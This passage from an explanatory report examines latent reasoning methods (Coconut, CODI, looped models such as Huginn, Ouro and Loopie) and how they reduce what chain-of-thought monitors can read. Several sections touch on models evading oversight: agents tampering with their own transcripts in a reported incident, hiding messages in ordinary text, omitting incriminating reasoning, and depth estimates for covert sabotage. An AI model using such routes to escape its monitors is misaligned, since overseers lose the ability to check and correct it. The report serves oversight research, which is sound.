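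Roger's unit is much larger than a gate. At four heavy operations per layer, the smallest Gemma model performs 104 in a pass, while its circuit depth is 4,490. He also compares models with humans. If a neuron takes a millisecond to respond, a brain can perform 100,000 serial operations in 100 seconds, and a person can think of a lie in much less time.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute objects that such bounds offer little protection. In remarks quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, he says the circuit complexity experts he has asked so far agree that a depth bound has to be "very low" to be of much use. He calls a bound in the hundreds "a fake bound" and compares it to a company saying it monitors the chain of thought but not mentioning error rates.

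The mathematics supports him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result that implies, under widely believed conjectures, that circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve a standard planning problem. The smallest Gemma model takes in about 38 million numbers at full length, and the base-2 logarithm of 38 million is about 25. The model's depth bound is 4,490, about 180 times that. Theorems about logarithmic depth ignore constant factors, so they don't rule out any particular plan at this depth.

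There is also some experimental support, as the post that quotes Irving cites research in which having about 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of the no-CoT time horizon. If that relationship held, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long, so "within a factor of two" would be less reassuring than it sounds. The post warns that the experiments had several confounders, and that running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones.

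A bound might still be useful if it were low compared with the depth a model would need to escape oversight. The post's author guesses that twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a model to work out a robust way to fake the records of its actions, but that 10 or 20 times might be enough. The necessary depth may also be lower than researchers once thought. In a 2026 hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, AI agents tampered with their own transcripts. A model that can do this only needs to find a way to falsify what the monitor sees, rather than finish a whole plan in one forward pass. It can then do the rest of its thinking unobserved.

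Irving's objection therefore seems right as a response to any claim that a depth bound alone makes a model safe. It is weaker when engineers use depth to compare designs, because a thousandfold increase would be worrying whatever the threshold is.

### Whether the required writing is honest

Even a very low bound would guarantee only that intermediate results pass through tokens. Roger's test explicitly allows the text to be unfaithful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a transformer could in principle hide messages undetectably in ordinary-looking text, and they expect that fine-tuning a model to do so would eventually succeed. But in the studies they cite, models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks they could do only with written steps.

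Researchers can look for a private code by rewording the model's reasoning without changing its ordinary meaning, then letting the model continue. If the model does worse, it may have been relying on something in the text that people can't see. It may also just be unused to the new style, so researchers first train it briefly on examples of the reworded reasoning.

However, a model can leave out something important without using a code, as in METR's example of the clue attributed to a dream. OpenAI found that Astra, despite the modest depth Pachocki described, was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

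## Coconut: replacing written steps with continuous thoughts

Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought) trains a language model to do its intermediate steps in continuous thoughts instead of written tokens. Researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego published the method in December 2024. It remains the clearest case of written steps being removed, because the same model starts training by writing out every step and finishes by writing none.

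In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) gave two reasons for replacing written steps with continuous thoughts. Doing so saves the computation spent on filler words, and brain imaging shows that people's language areas stay largely inactive during many reasoning tasks. The second reason seems weaker because a language model, unlike a person, learned nearly everything it can do from text.

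### The loop

A Coconut model answers a question as follows.

1. It reads the question and a special marker that opens the latent mode.
2. It runs a forward pass. Instead of turning the last hidden state into a token, it uses that state as its input at the next position.
3. It runs again, now with the question and the first thought as input, and produces a second thought. This repeats a set number of times.
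4. The program inserts a closing marker, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

The swap is possible because a hidden state and the list of numbers that stands for a token have the same length, 768 in the model that Hao and colleagues mainly used. They also trained a small classifier to decide when the model should stop thinking, but it worked about as well as a fixed number of thoughts, so they kept the fixed number. Every problem therefore gets the same number of thoughts, and a reader can't even use the length of the reasoning to tell an easy problem from a hard one.

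A single forward pass has a serial depth of *D*. With *k* continuous thoughts, the longest unreadable chain of computation grows from *D* to about (*k* + 1) × *D*.

### Removing the steps one at a time

Nobody has a collection of correct continuous thoughts for a model to imitate, as *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) points out. Coconut's training therefore starts from written solutions. One problem in the training format concerns a man who cuts his grass to 2 inches. It grows half an inch a month, he has it cut again when it reaches 4 inches, and each cut costs $100. How much does he pay in a year? The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, then 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, then 12 ÷ 4 = 3, then 100 × 3 = 300. Training on arithmetic replaces each step with two thoughts, from the front:

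| Stage | Between the question and the answer "300" |
|---|---|
| 0 | All four written steps |
| 1 | 2 thoughts, then the last three steps |
| 2 | 4 thoughts, then the last two steps |
| 3 | 6 thoughts, then the last step |
| 4 | 6 thoughts |

At every stage, training adjusts the model to predict the remaining text better. It never scores the thoughts themselves, so the first two don't have to represent "4 − 2 = 2", as long as they help with what comes next. Hao and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the model may find a better way to represent a step than words. It is also why a thought has no agreed meaning that an outsider could look up.

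The stages were essential. When the researchers went straight to the last one, the model got 14.4 per cent of the arithmetic problems right, slightly worse than a model trained only on questions and answers. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the cause in a similar model. When they trained on final answers alone, most of the training signal reached the first thought and little reached the other five. The thoughts also drifted away from the written steps. So Coconut needs a lot of readable reasoning to train on, although it produces none afterwards.

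### Where Coconut won and lost

The main experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers that was already old and tiny in 2024. The problems came from three datasets. GSM8k consists of school word problems like the one about the grass. ProntoQA asks true-or-false questions about invented categories ("every yumpus is a lorpus"). ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues built, gives about 36 such statements and asks, for example, whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Many statements lead to dead ends, so a solver has to plan.

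The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, how many tokens and thoughts the model generated, including the answer.

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| Answer only | 16.5 (2.2) | 93.8 (3.0) | 76.7 (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Coconut's stages, with pauses instead of thoughts | 24.1 (2.2) | 100.0 (3.0) | 96.6 (8.2) |

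On GSM8k, Coconut was almost three times as fast as written reasoning (0.09 seconds a problem against 0.26) but nearly nine percentage points less accurate. On ProsQA, it was both faster and almost 20 points more accurate. The ProsQA result made continuous thoughts look like a better way to reason, as well as a faster one.

The last row somewhat weakens that reading. A pause is a fixed symbol that gives the model another position to compute in, but carries no result from one forward pass to the next. With pauses in place of thoughts, the same staged training gave 96.6 per cent on ProsQA, so nearly all of the gain there must have come from the gradual removal of text rather than from the loop. Hao and colleagues concede that computing capacity may not limit models on the two logic tasks. The loop did matter on GSM8k, where thoughts scored ten points higher than pauses.

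Larger models gained less. Llama 3.2-3B scored 26.0 per cent on GSM8k when it answered without any reasoning steps and 31.7 per cent with Coconut, while Llama 3-8B rose only from 42.2 to 43.6 per cent. The researchers suggest that extensive language training makes it harder for a model to switch to continuous thoughts.

### CODI

Two months after Coconut, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, kept the loop and replaced the staged training. Their model does two tasks on each training problem. In one it learns to write out the steps and the answer. In the other it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. Both tasks reach the words "The answer is:", and training pulls the hidden states at that colon in the latent task towards the hidden states at the same colon in the written task:

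total error = error on the written task + error on the latent task + distance between the two sets of hidden states at the colon

The colon is a sensible place to do this because, in the written task, the model has by then read every step and is about to answer, so its hidden states should contain what it got from those steps. The researchers left the final written step out of the training text because the model could otherwise copy the result from it. Leaving that step in lowered accuracy on GSM8k from 43.7 per cent to 31.7. Removing the distance term instead lowered it to 24.5.

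CODI scored 43.7 per cent, almost matching the 44.1 per cent that GPT-2 reached with written steps in the same experiments, and it ran 2.7 times as fast. Coconut's weakness in arithmetic was therefore largely due to its training. But the gap was wider with a larger model, Llama 3.2-1B, which scored 55.6 per cent with CODI and 61.6 per cent with written steps. Shen and colleagues tested mostly mathematics, and they warn that the training signal may reach the early thoughts poorly on problems that need longer chains.

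### Whether the answer depends on the thoughts

A model can produce six thoughts without using them to reach its answer. Researchers can test for this by damaging or removing the thoughts and seeing whether the answer changes, much as Zaman and Srivastava replaced written reasoning with dots.

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, ran such a check on four training methods. Coconut and CODI count as weak supervision, because training judges the thoughts mainly by what follows them. The other two are stricter. SIM-CoT requires that a decoder can reconstruct the matching written step from each thought, and CoLaR requires each thought to match an average of the tokens it replaces. Just before the model answered, the researchers drowned its latent state in random noise. These are the percentages of correct answers for a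 Llama model with a billion parameters:

| Method | Supervision | GSM8k, clean | GSM8k, noise | ProsQA, clean | ProsQA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Weak | 37.0 | 20.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI | Weak | 55.6 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 56.0 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| CoLaR | Strong | 25.2 | 3.3 | 98.2 | 60.9 |

On ProsQA, where a guess is right half the time, only CoLaR seems to depend on its thoughts. On GSM8k all four methods use them, and the two strict methods depend on them more. Cui and colleagues also report that the same noise reduces the score of a model with written steps to almost zero. That comparison is hard to trust because the model's score on ProsQA fell to 0.4 per cent, far below guessing, so the noise probably left it unable to produce an answer.

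In a small model tested on school arithmetic, SIM-CoT matched CODI's accuracy while relying more on thoughts that correspond to written steps. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to read latent reasoning.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, trained GPT-2 and three other small models with Coconut on ProsQA, then removed the thoughts. No model lost more than one percentage point of accuracy. The models seem to find the answer in a single forward pass and then carry it through the thoughts. This is plausible because the shortest route to the answer averages 3.8 links and GPT-2 has 12 layers. This behavior apparently develops during training. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in the middle stages of training, Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA rose while altering its thoughts affected its answers less.

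In a further test, *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) swapped the reasoning between unrelated exam questions. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 75.2 to 37.3 per cent when it received another question's written steps, but only from 71.3 to 69.9 per cent when it received another question's continuous thoughts. The paper concludes that Coconut's thoughts are little more than placeholders. That may go too far, because the researchers fine-tuned their models on the logic puzzles in ProntoQA and then tested them on general knowledge, where thoughts learned from those puzzles might have helped little anyway.

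The evidence fairly consistently shows that models use their continuous thoughts for arithmetic and mostly ignore them on logic puzzles. No one can tell from accuracy alone whether a model is using them.

### How much a thought can carry

Continuous thoughts attract enthusiasm largely because a hidden state can hold far more information than a token. In GPT-2, specifying one of about 50,000 tokens takes 15.6 bits, while a hidden state of 768 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes 12,288 bits, nearly 800 times as many.

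But 12,288 bits is the space the state takes up in memory. A photograph of a handwritten 7 can fill two megabytes and still tell the recipient only which of ten digits somebody wrote. Similarly, if two hidden states differ in the last decimal places and the rest of the model responds to both in the same way, the difference carries no information that the model can use. The supervision study by Chen and colleagues expresses this with a quantity *B*, the number of reliable bits in each number:

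- written steps carry at most: tokens × log₂(vocabulary size)
- continuous thoughts carry at most: thoughts × width × *B*

A GPT-2 thought holds the full 12,288 bits if *B* is 16 and 768 bits if *B* is 1, which is still about 49 times as much as a token. The advantage disappears when *B* falls to about 0.02. Both expressions are upper limits, and text falls well short of its limit because grammar makes many words predictable. Noise or accidental correlations from the training data may also take up a thought's capacity.

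Accuracy gives a rough idea of how far the information a model stores can exceed what it uses. On GSM8k, the written chains had about 23 tokens before the answer and could carry at most about 360 bits. Coconut's six thoughts took up 73,728 bits, but the model was less accurate than with written chains.

### Several routes in one state

A model solving a ProsQA puzzle in writing has to commit to a route. If it writes "Alex is a lempus" and that route doesn't reach the answer, it has to back up or invent a link, and GPT-2 often invented one. Hao and colleagues claimed that a continuous thought could keep several routes open because it doesn't have to name a single category. They compared this to breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level at a time instead of following one branch to its end.

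For evidence, they interrupted the model after one thought, made it continue in words, and looked at the probability it gave to each category that Alex directly belonged to. "Lempus" came first among four, with 0.33. When they interrupted it after two thoughts, "rorpus" came first, with 0.87, and the route to rorpus goes through a different category, "grimpus". So the first thought had not fixed the route through lempus. But any language model spreads its probability over several possible next words, so the spread alone can't show that it is searching several routes.

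*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), co-written by several of Coconut's designers, gives a mathematical argument that such a search is possible. It considers whether one point in a network can be reached from another. For a network of *n* points in which no shortest route is longer than *D* links, a two-layer transformer can find the answer with *D* continuous thoughts. The best known method using written steps needs a number of steps that grows as *n*², though the paper leaves open whether written reasoning requires that many. The proof shows that suitable parameter settings exist, and in the paper's experiments training arrived at solutions that matched them.

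Later tests suggest that a model which has already learned ordinary language doesn't readily pick up such a search. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues followed a fine-tuned GPT-2 through its thoughts on ProsQA, the final answer dominated from the start, with no sign of a search moving outwards. They also tested a related technique that feeds an unmodified model a blend of several tokens at each step, and found that the model treated the blend almost exactly like the most probable token in it. They think that ordinary language training teaches a model to settle on one word in its last layers. By contrast, small models that they trained from scratch with continuous thoughts kept some probability on neighbouring categories. Their accuracy also depended on these thoughts, falling from 94.5 per cent to 13.8 per cent without them in a two-layer model.

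The evidence from arithmetic is more mixed. Cui and colleagues had an improved version of Coconut do part of a GSM8k problem in continuous thoughts, then finish it in words 100 times with random variation. After one latent step, the 100 attempts gave 28 different final answers on average, compared with 9 after one written step, so continuous thoughts seem to leave more possibilities open. But the number fell to 16 after five latent steps, whereas a breadth-first search would have kept adding branches. This is stronger evidence against a literal reading of the breadth-first search claim than against a looser one, since Hao and colleagues also expected the model to discard bad routes along the way.

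The extra possibilities made the model more likely to reach the right answer in at least one of its 100 attempts, but did not make its most frequent answer more accurate. With one latent step, at least one attempt was right for 82 per cent of the problems, against 62 per cent with one written step. The most frequent answer was right about 44 per cent of the time in both cases, and with five latent steps it was right less often than with written reasoning.

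Two other findings also cast doubt on the idea that continuous thoughts naturally search in parallel. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which neither Coconut nor CODI benefited from training on several valid solutions to each problem, though this should help if a thought can hold several routes. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) got conflicting results on yes-or-no questions. By one measure the model settled on an answer early, but by another both answers remained candidates until the last thought.

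Designers can still deliberately train a model to represent several hypotheses in one thought. *MUX* (2026) describes a method that does this by training each thought to be a weighted blend of the tokens it replaces. The method beat the others it was compared with on two search benchmarks.

### What an observer loses

Even an imperfect written chain shows the order of the steps and where an error occurred, lets a person correct a step, and leaves a log that people can use later. A person watching a Coconut model loses all of these, whether or not its continuous thoughts do any searching.

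Six thoughts in a row look like six steps, but they needn't correspond to steps at all. Li and colleagues altered one step at a time on GSM8k and traced the effects. In models that wrote their reasoning, a change mostly affected the next step. In Coconut, early thoughts often influenced the last one directly, skipping those between. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small CODI model on chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds the next. They found the intermediate results among its thoughts when a chain had two or three operations. With four or more, they could usually find only the last one or two. An observer who assumes that the third thought contains the third step may well be looking in the wrong place. (Attempts to decode these states have a section of their own below.)

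Hao and colleagues had trouble locating reasoning errors when they scored their own models. When GPT-2 wrote out its route through a ProsQA puzzle, they could classify the route as a correct path, a needlessly long path, a path with invented links or a valid path to the wrong destination. When a model reasoned entirely in continuous thoughts, they could only mark its answer correct or incorrect. The written chains were wrong more often, but a reader could catch an invented link such as "every yumpus is a rempus" by checking it against the question. The doctor from the dosing example would have the same problem with a Coconut model, which would give her only the answer "standard dose".

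She would also have no way to repair the calculation. With written steps, she can insert the missing factor, change 33.3 to 28.3 and let the model continue. In a hidden state, she would have to know which of hundreds of numbers to change, and by how much. In several of the models that Li and colleagues tested, setting a single thought to zero changed the answer to between 10 and 20 per cent of GSM8k problems, or more, but changing a wrong answer to the right one would be much harder. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) attributes the difficulty of supervising, inspecting or correcting such states to their lack of fixed reference points. It proposes converting them into a limited set of latent tokens, each with a meaning that a decoder can put into words.

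A hospital could easily save a log of continuous thoughts with every recommendation, since six GPT-2 thoughts fit into about 9 kilobytes. But an investigator who opened the log after a patient had been harmed would find 4,608 numbers. To do anything with them, she would need the exact version of the model that produced them, because the same numbers would mean something else, or nothing, in another version.

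## Huginn and looped transformers: more computation before each word

Huginn is a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that runs some of its layers many times before it writes each word. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) described it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, two months after Coconut appeared. Unlike Coconut, which removes the written steps, Huginn still writes ordinary text, but its extra computation between words is unseen.

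### Eight layers that can do the work of 132

Huginn produces a token as follows.

1. Two opening layers turn the text so far into hidden states, *e*.
2. The model takes a list of random numbers, *s*₀, as its starting state.
3. A core block of four layers combines *e* with *s*₀ to produce *s*₁, then combines *e* with *s*₁ to produce *s*₂, and so on for *r* loops.
4. Two closing layers turn the last state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

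In symbols:

*s*ᵢ = Core(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* from 1 to *r*

effective depth = 2 + 4*r* + 2

The core receives *e* again in every loop so that the text continues to influence the processing. When the researchers started from different random numbers, the states followed much the same path.

The number of loops varied at random during Huginn's training. The average was 32, with most draws somewhat lower and a few much higher. The finished model therefore works with many different loop counts, and whoever runs it can choose one. But a model doesn't necessarily benefit from extra loops. In an earlier, failed training run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and it predicted text equally well with one loop or 32.

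### What the extra loops bought

These are the percentages of correct answers on two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

| Loops | Effective depth | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34.9 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 20 | 57.2 | 23.0 | 23.3 |
| 8 | 36 | 66.1 | 32.5 | 24.9 |
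| 16 | 68 | 68.4 | 34.4 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 31.4 |

The effect was larger on the word problems in GSM8K, where Huginn solved none with one loop and 42 per cent with 32 loops (35 per cent under stricter marking). The model wrote out its steps on this test, so the loops improved its written reasoning rather than replacing it.

The model benefited from more loops when the prompt contained more information. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, but after about 32 when it also contained 25 to 50 solved examples. Geiping and colleagues also let the model stop looping once another loop barely changed its prediction. It then used about 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. An overseer could therefore use a log of loop counts to see roughly where the model did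 more computation, but not what it computed.

### Text with longer gaps

If Huginn writes a chain of thought, people can still read and check it in the usual way. Each loop adds to the opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation without a readable step. The count normally restarts with each new word, whereas in Coconut it keeps growing until the answer.

The gap between written words can still be long. Huginn runs through 132 layers before each word, while the 12-layer GPT-2 used in Coconut could run through 84 between question and answer, counting six thoughts and the pass that starts the answer.

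Two other differences make looping easier to adopt. Huginn learned from ordinary text, code and mathematics, without the written solutions that Coconut needs for training. Its operator can also change the number of loops after training without changing the parameters, whereas Coconut's number of thoughts is set during training. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge the concern that moving reasoning into hidden states makes oversight harder. They reply that researchers can analyse those states, and the next section covers attempts to do so.

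### From 32 loops to two

Later models used fewer loops. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a pair of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. The researchers began training with eight loops, but the model's errors jumped erratically, so they cut the number to four. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model released in July 2026 that runs each layer twice before moving to the next.

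| Model | Separate layers | Loops | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 8 | 32 on average | 132 |
| Ouro (2.6 billion) | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Loopie (20 billion) | 27 | 2 | 54 |

The loop count alone is a poor guide to how much computation a model can do without writing it down. Ouro has an eighth of Huginn's loops but is deeper, because its loop contains all 48 layers. Loopie is barely deeper than the ordinary 48-layer model its designers compared it with.

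Several companies released looped models in November 2026. Z.ai's flagship, GLM-5.4, has 750 billion parameters and runs a block of its layers twice. Z.ai compares it to models three or four times its size, but *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) points out that the release contained no benchmark scores for it. SenseTime's Loop-9B also reruns some of its layers, according to TechNode's *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation* (2026). Inkling 2 Mini, which is small enough for a laptop, runs its middle layers three times. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) advertises that this lets the model reach the right answer in fewer tokens. Using fewer tokens gives customers faster answers but leaves a monitor less text to read.

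### Whether many loops pay

Looping saves memory because the model stores one set of layers and uses it repeatedly. Ouro's two models matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. But looping doesn't save computation, since running four layers 32 times takes as much arithmetic as running 128 different layers once. Each extra loop also delays the next word, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out.

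Gao and colleagues therefore argue that a looped model should be compared with an ordinary model that took the same amount of compute to train. By their count, that means comparing Huginn with a 112-billion-parameter model. This seems too harsh, because it multiplies all 3.5 billion of Huginn's parameters by 32 when only the 1.5 billion in the core are looped. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took about as much compute as training a 32-billion-parameter model. Even so, Huginn performed only about as well as the first generation of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, though Huginn was trained on less text and its designers had little chance to refine the training.

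Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, estimated the value of a loop from 116 training runs with one, two, four or eight loops. They fitted this formula:

effective parameters = parameters used once + *r*^0.46 × looped parameters

An exponent of 1 would mean that repeating a layer is as good as adding a new one, and 0 would mean that repetition is useless. At 0.46, four loops make the looped part perform like one about 1.9 times its size, but use four times the computation. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicted text about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. The exponent fell to 0.38 when the researchers trained only through the last few loops, as Huginn's designers had done to save memory, and rose to 0.65 when they gave the model extra channels for passing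 information between loops.

Loopie handles the extra computation differently. Its designers took an ordinary 48-layer model, kept 24 layers and ran each twice. This took the same arithmetic but roughly half the memory for intermediate results, so each chip could process twice as much text at once and spend less time idle. They used the time saved to make the model larger. The final version does about 42 per cent more arithmetic per token than the ordinary model in the same training time, and overtook it after roughly 600 billion tokens of training. Much of the advantage therefore comes from better use of the hardware. When the designers tried higher loop counts, the marginal benefit was greatest at two.

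The best number of loops may not remain two. He, Li and colleagues (*Looping Beyond Twice*, 2026) found two reasons why further loops fail in mixture-of-experts models like Loopie. The numbers in the hidden state grow with each loop until training becomes unstable, and the model keeps choosing the same experts, so later loops add little. They shrank each loop's changes, fed the original input back in and let every loop choose its own experts. With roughly equal computation, a 700-million-parameter model then did best at five loops, although its average accuracy rose only from 38.8 to 39.5 per cent. A larger model improved up to nine loops, from 42.4 to 47.7 per cent, when the researchers didn't hold computation equal.

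At present, then, the economics favour a handful of loops, but the limit comes partly from training problems that researchers are solving.

### Two runs of 32 layers or one of 64

Looping became a public controversy in September 2026, after a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used it (Astra is covered in its own section). One side argued that the difficulty of monitoring depends on total depth, so 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that the looped model might be slightly easier to monitor, because both runs must use the same parameters.

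Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in the same post, replied that a modest depth today is consistent with a "dial" that is "currently set to a low depth but could be trivially increased". A company could do nearly all of a looped model's training at a low loop count and raise the count later, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. Making an ordinary model deeper is slower and more expensive because it means training a new one. If one company gained a few points by raising the loop count, its competitors would be under pressure to do the same.

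Huginn shows that such a dial can exist, since it runs at up to 64 loops, twice its training average. But its designers prepared it for this by varying the number of loops throughout training. Ouro's larger reasoning model, trained with at most four loops, solved about 50 per cent of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition at four loops and only 24 per cent at eight. *Parcae* (2026) also reports that the gains from adding loops after training level off. So a company can't rely on extra loops to improve every looped model, though it can train one to make use of them.

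A small experiment in the Ouro paper bears on both arguments. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained tiny models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, giving the answer at once with no written steps. All three models below do the same amount of layer computation:

| Arrangement | Correct on the longest expressions |
|---|---|
| 12 separate layers, run once | 34.8% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 35.1% |
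| 3 layers, run four times | 92.2% |

With two loops, the model did no better than one with separate layers, which fits the claim that running 32 layers twice is much like having 64. With four loops, it did far better at the kind of multi-step work that worries overseers, where the steps aren't written down. These models were trained on a single artificial task, so the size of the gap may not carry over to large models. The result still counts against a reader's comment under the Astra post that looping offers little beyond better use of memory.

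It is uncertain how much extra depth would make a model much better at evading monitors. The post cites a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to do so on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. Two loops would fall well short of that range. Huginn's 32 loops give it 16 times the depth it would have with one, which would be well past the range if repeated layers counted as much as new ones.

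Being able to change the loop count also complicates approval. Suppose a hospital tests a looped model for dosing advice at four loops, and the supplier later switches it to eight. The parameters stay the same, so a check of the model's version would find no change. But the advice could get better or worse, and the model could do more computation between the words the doctor reads. The hospital would need to record the loop count as part of what it approved.

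### When loops share their memory

The reassuring argument about depth assumes that unseen work starts over with each word. Whether it does depends on how the model stores its attention states, the numbers each layer saves for each token for use in processing later tokens. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only its own saved states, so results can't move back down to earlier layers. The same is true of a looped model if it keeps a separate store for every loop.

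Separate stores take up a lot of memory. At 32 loops, Huginn's core needs 128 sets of saved states instead of four. Geiping and colleagues therefore tried a fixed number of slots, with later loops overwriting earlier ones. With 16 slots and 32 loops, this can happen:

1. While the model works on one word, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 had saved.
2. On the next word, loop 1 consults that slot and receives a result from loop 17.
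3. The model builds on this result for 16 more loops and saves the outcome in the same slot, where loop 1 of the following word can use it.

Each new word then adds 16 loops, or 64 layers, to a single unseen chain of computation. Over 1,000 words the chain could reach about 64,000 layers, compared with 132 if every loop had its own store. The model would still write text, but the chain wouldn't have to pass through it, so the words could in principle be filler. This weakens the argument that long enough reasoning has to appear in writing.

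Sharing seems to reduce accuracy very little. On a conversation test, Huginn scored about the same with four slots as with separate stores. When the Ouro researchers kept only the last loop's states while the model wrote, its accuracy on GSM8K was 78.9 per cent, the same as with all four loops' states. When they kept only the first loop's, which would have prevented results from moving back down, accuracy fell to 18.7 per cent. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that keeping only the last loop's states does less harm as the number of loops rises. The memory saving also grows with the number of loops, so sharing is most useful in the models that loop most.

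None of this shows that Huginn or Ouro reasons along such a chain. Their designers added sharing after training, so the models could not learn to use it, and the unchanged scores show only that sharing did little damage. Models trained with sharing could learn to use it, and *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) notes that shared stores may need such training to preserve accuracy. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang (2026) proposes a model designed to carry its final hidden state from each token to the next, so that its unseen depth grows with the text. Zhang says that any gains in reasoning "remain to be established".

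Designers can save memory without opening this path. In *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), one version of the model saves only the first loop's states, and its later loops learn to work with them, so nothing from a later loop reaches an earlier one. A model's depth per word limits its unseen reasoning only if no loop can read what a later loop saved, so a company that reports this figure would also have to disclose which loops can read which saved states.

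## Reading the hidden steps: what decoding experiments recover

Anyone who runs a latent reasoning model can save every hidden state it produces. It is harder to turn those numbers into a statement about the reasoning and then test whether the statement is true. Most researchers use the logit lens, probes and activation patching to do this.

### Three tools and one sum

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) includes a problem in which Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. Over a weekend she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, for a total of 30 + 40 = 70 minutes. A small Coconut model answered 70 without writing any steps.

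The logit lens takes a hidden state from the middle of the computation and puts it through the step that normally produces the next word:

token probabilities = softmax(output matrix × normalised hidden state)

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The output matrix is the model's own, so nobody has to train anything, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out. For Carmen's puzzles, the lens gave these numbers for the six thoughts and the state that followed them:

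| State | Numbers among the three most probable tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 |
| 2 | 30, −20, 20 |
| 3 | none |
| 4 | 5, 8 |
| 5 | 40, 7.0, 44 |
| 6 | 30 |
| 7 | 70, 74 |

This looks very much like a worked solution with the multiplication signs missing. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the models rarely represent operators in a form the lens can detect. The lens also misses anything the models store in a form unlike their output words, and it can't show a number that takes several tokens to write.

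A probe can find some of what the lens misses. To build one for the crossword total, a researcher would run the model on thousands of similar problems, label each saved state with the correct total, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the state. The probe can predict only crossword totals. It may also predict them well when the state doesn't contain the total, for example because the state contains the number of crosswords, which usually rises with the total.

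Neither tool can show that the model used the 30 to get to 70, but activation patching can. The researcher runs the model on a second problem, in which Carmen solves 6 crosswords, and saves the state that now decodes to 60. The researcher then reruns the first problem with that state in place of the one that decoded to 30. If the answer changes from 70 to 100, the state carried the crossword total to the answer. If it stays at 70, the model may have ignored the state, or it may have had another copy of the total.

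Liang and Pan encountered the problem of copies in their small CODI model. Its task was to multiply, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50, then do the same again with a new number. The lens found the intermediate result in all six thoughts. The researchers then corrupted one of the inputs and patched in the correct state of one thought at a time. Patching the first thought recovered about 80 per cent of the accuracy and the second about 70 per cent, but patching later thoughts recovered none. Yet when they blocked the answer's access to all but one thought, the third or fourth was enough to keep most of the accuracy, so those thoughts held a usable copy that patching had missed.

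### Steps behind right and wrong answers

Before decoding anything, Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and of a one-billion-parameter Llama model needed their latent thoughts. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models rarely needed any, which matches the earlier tests on ProsQA. But models that wrote out their steps needed between 47 and 98 per cent of them.

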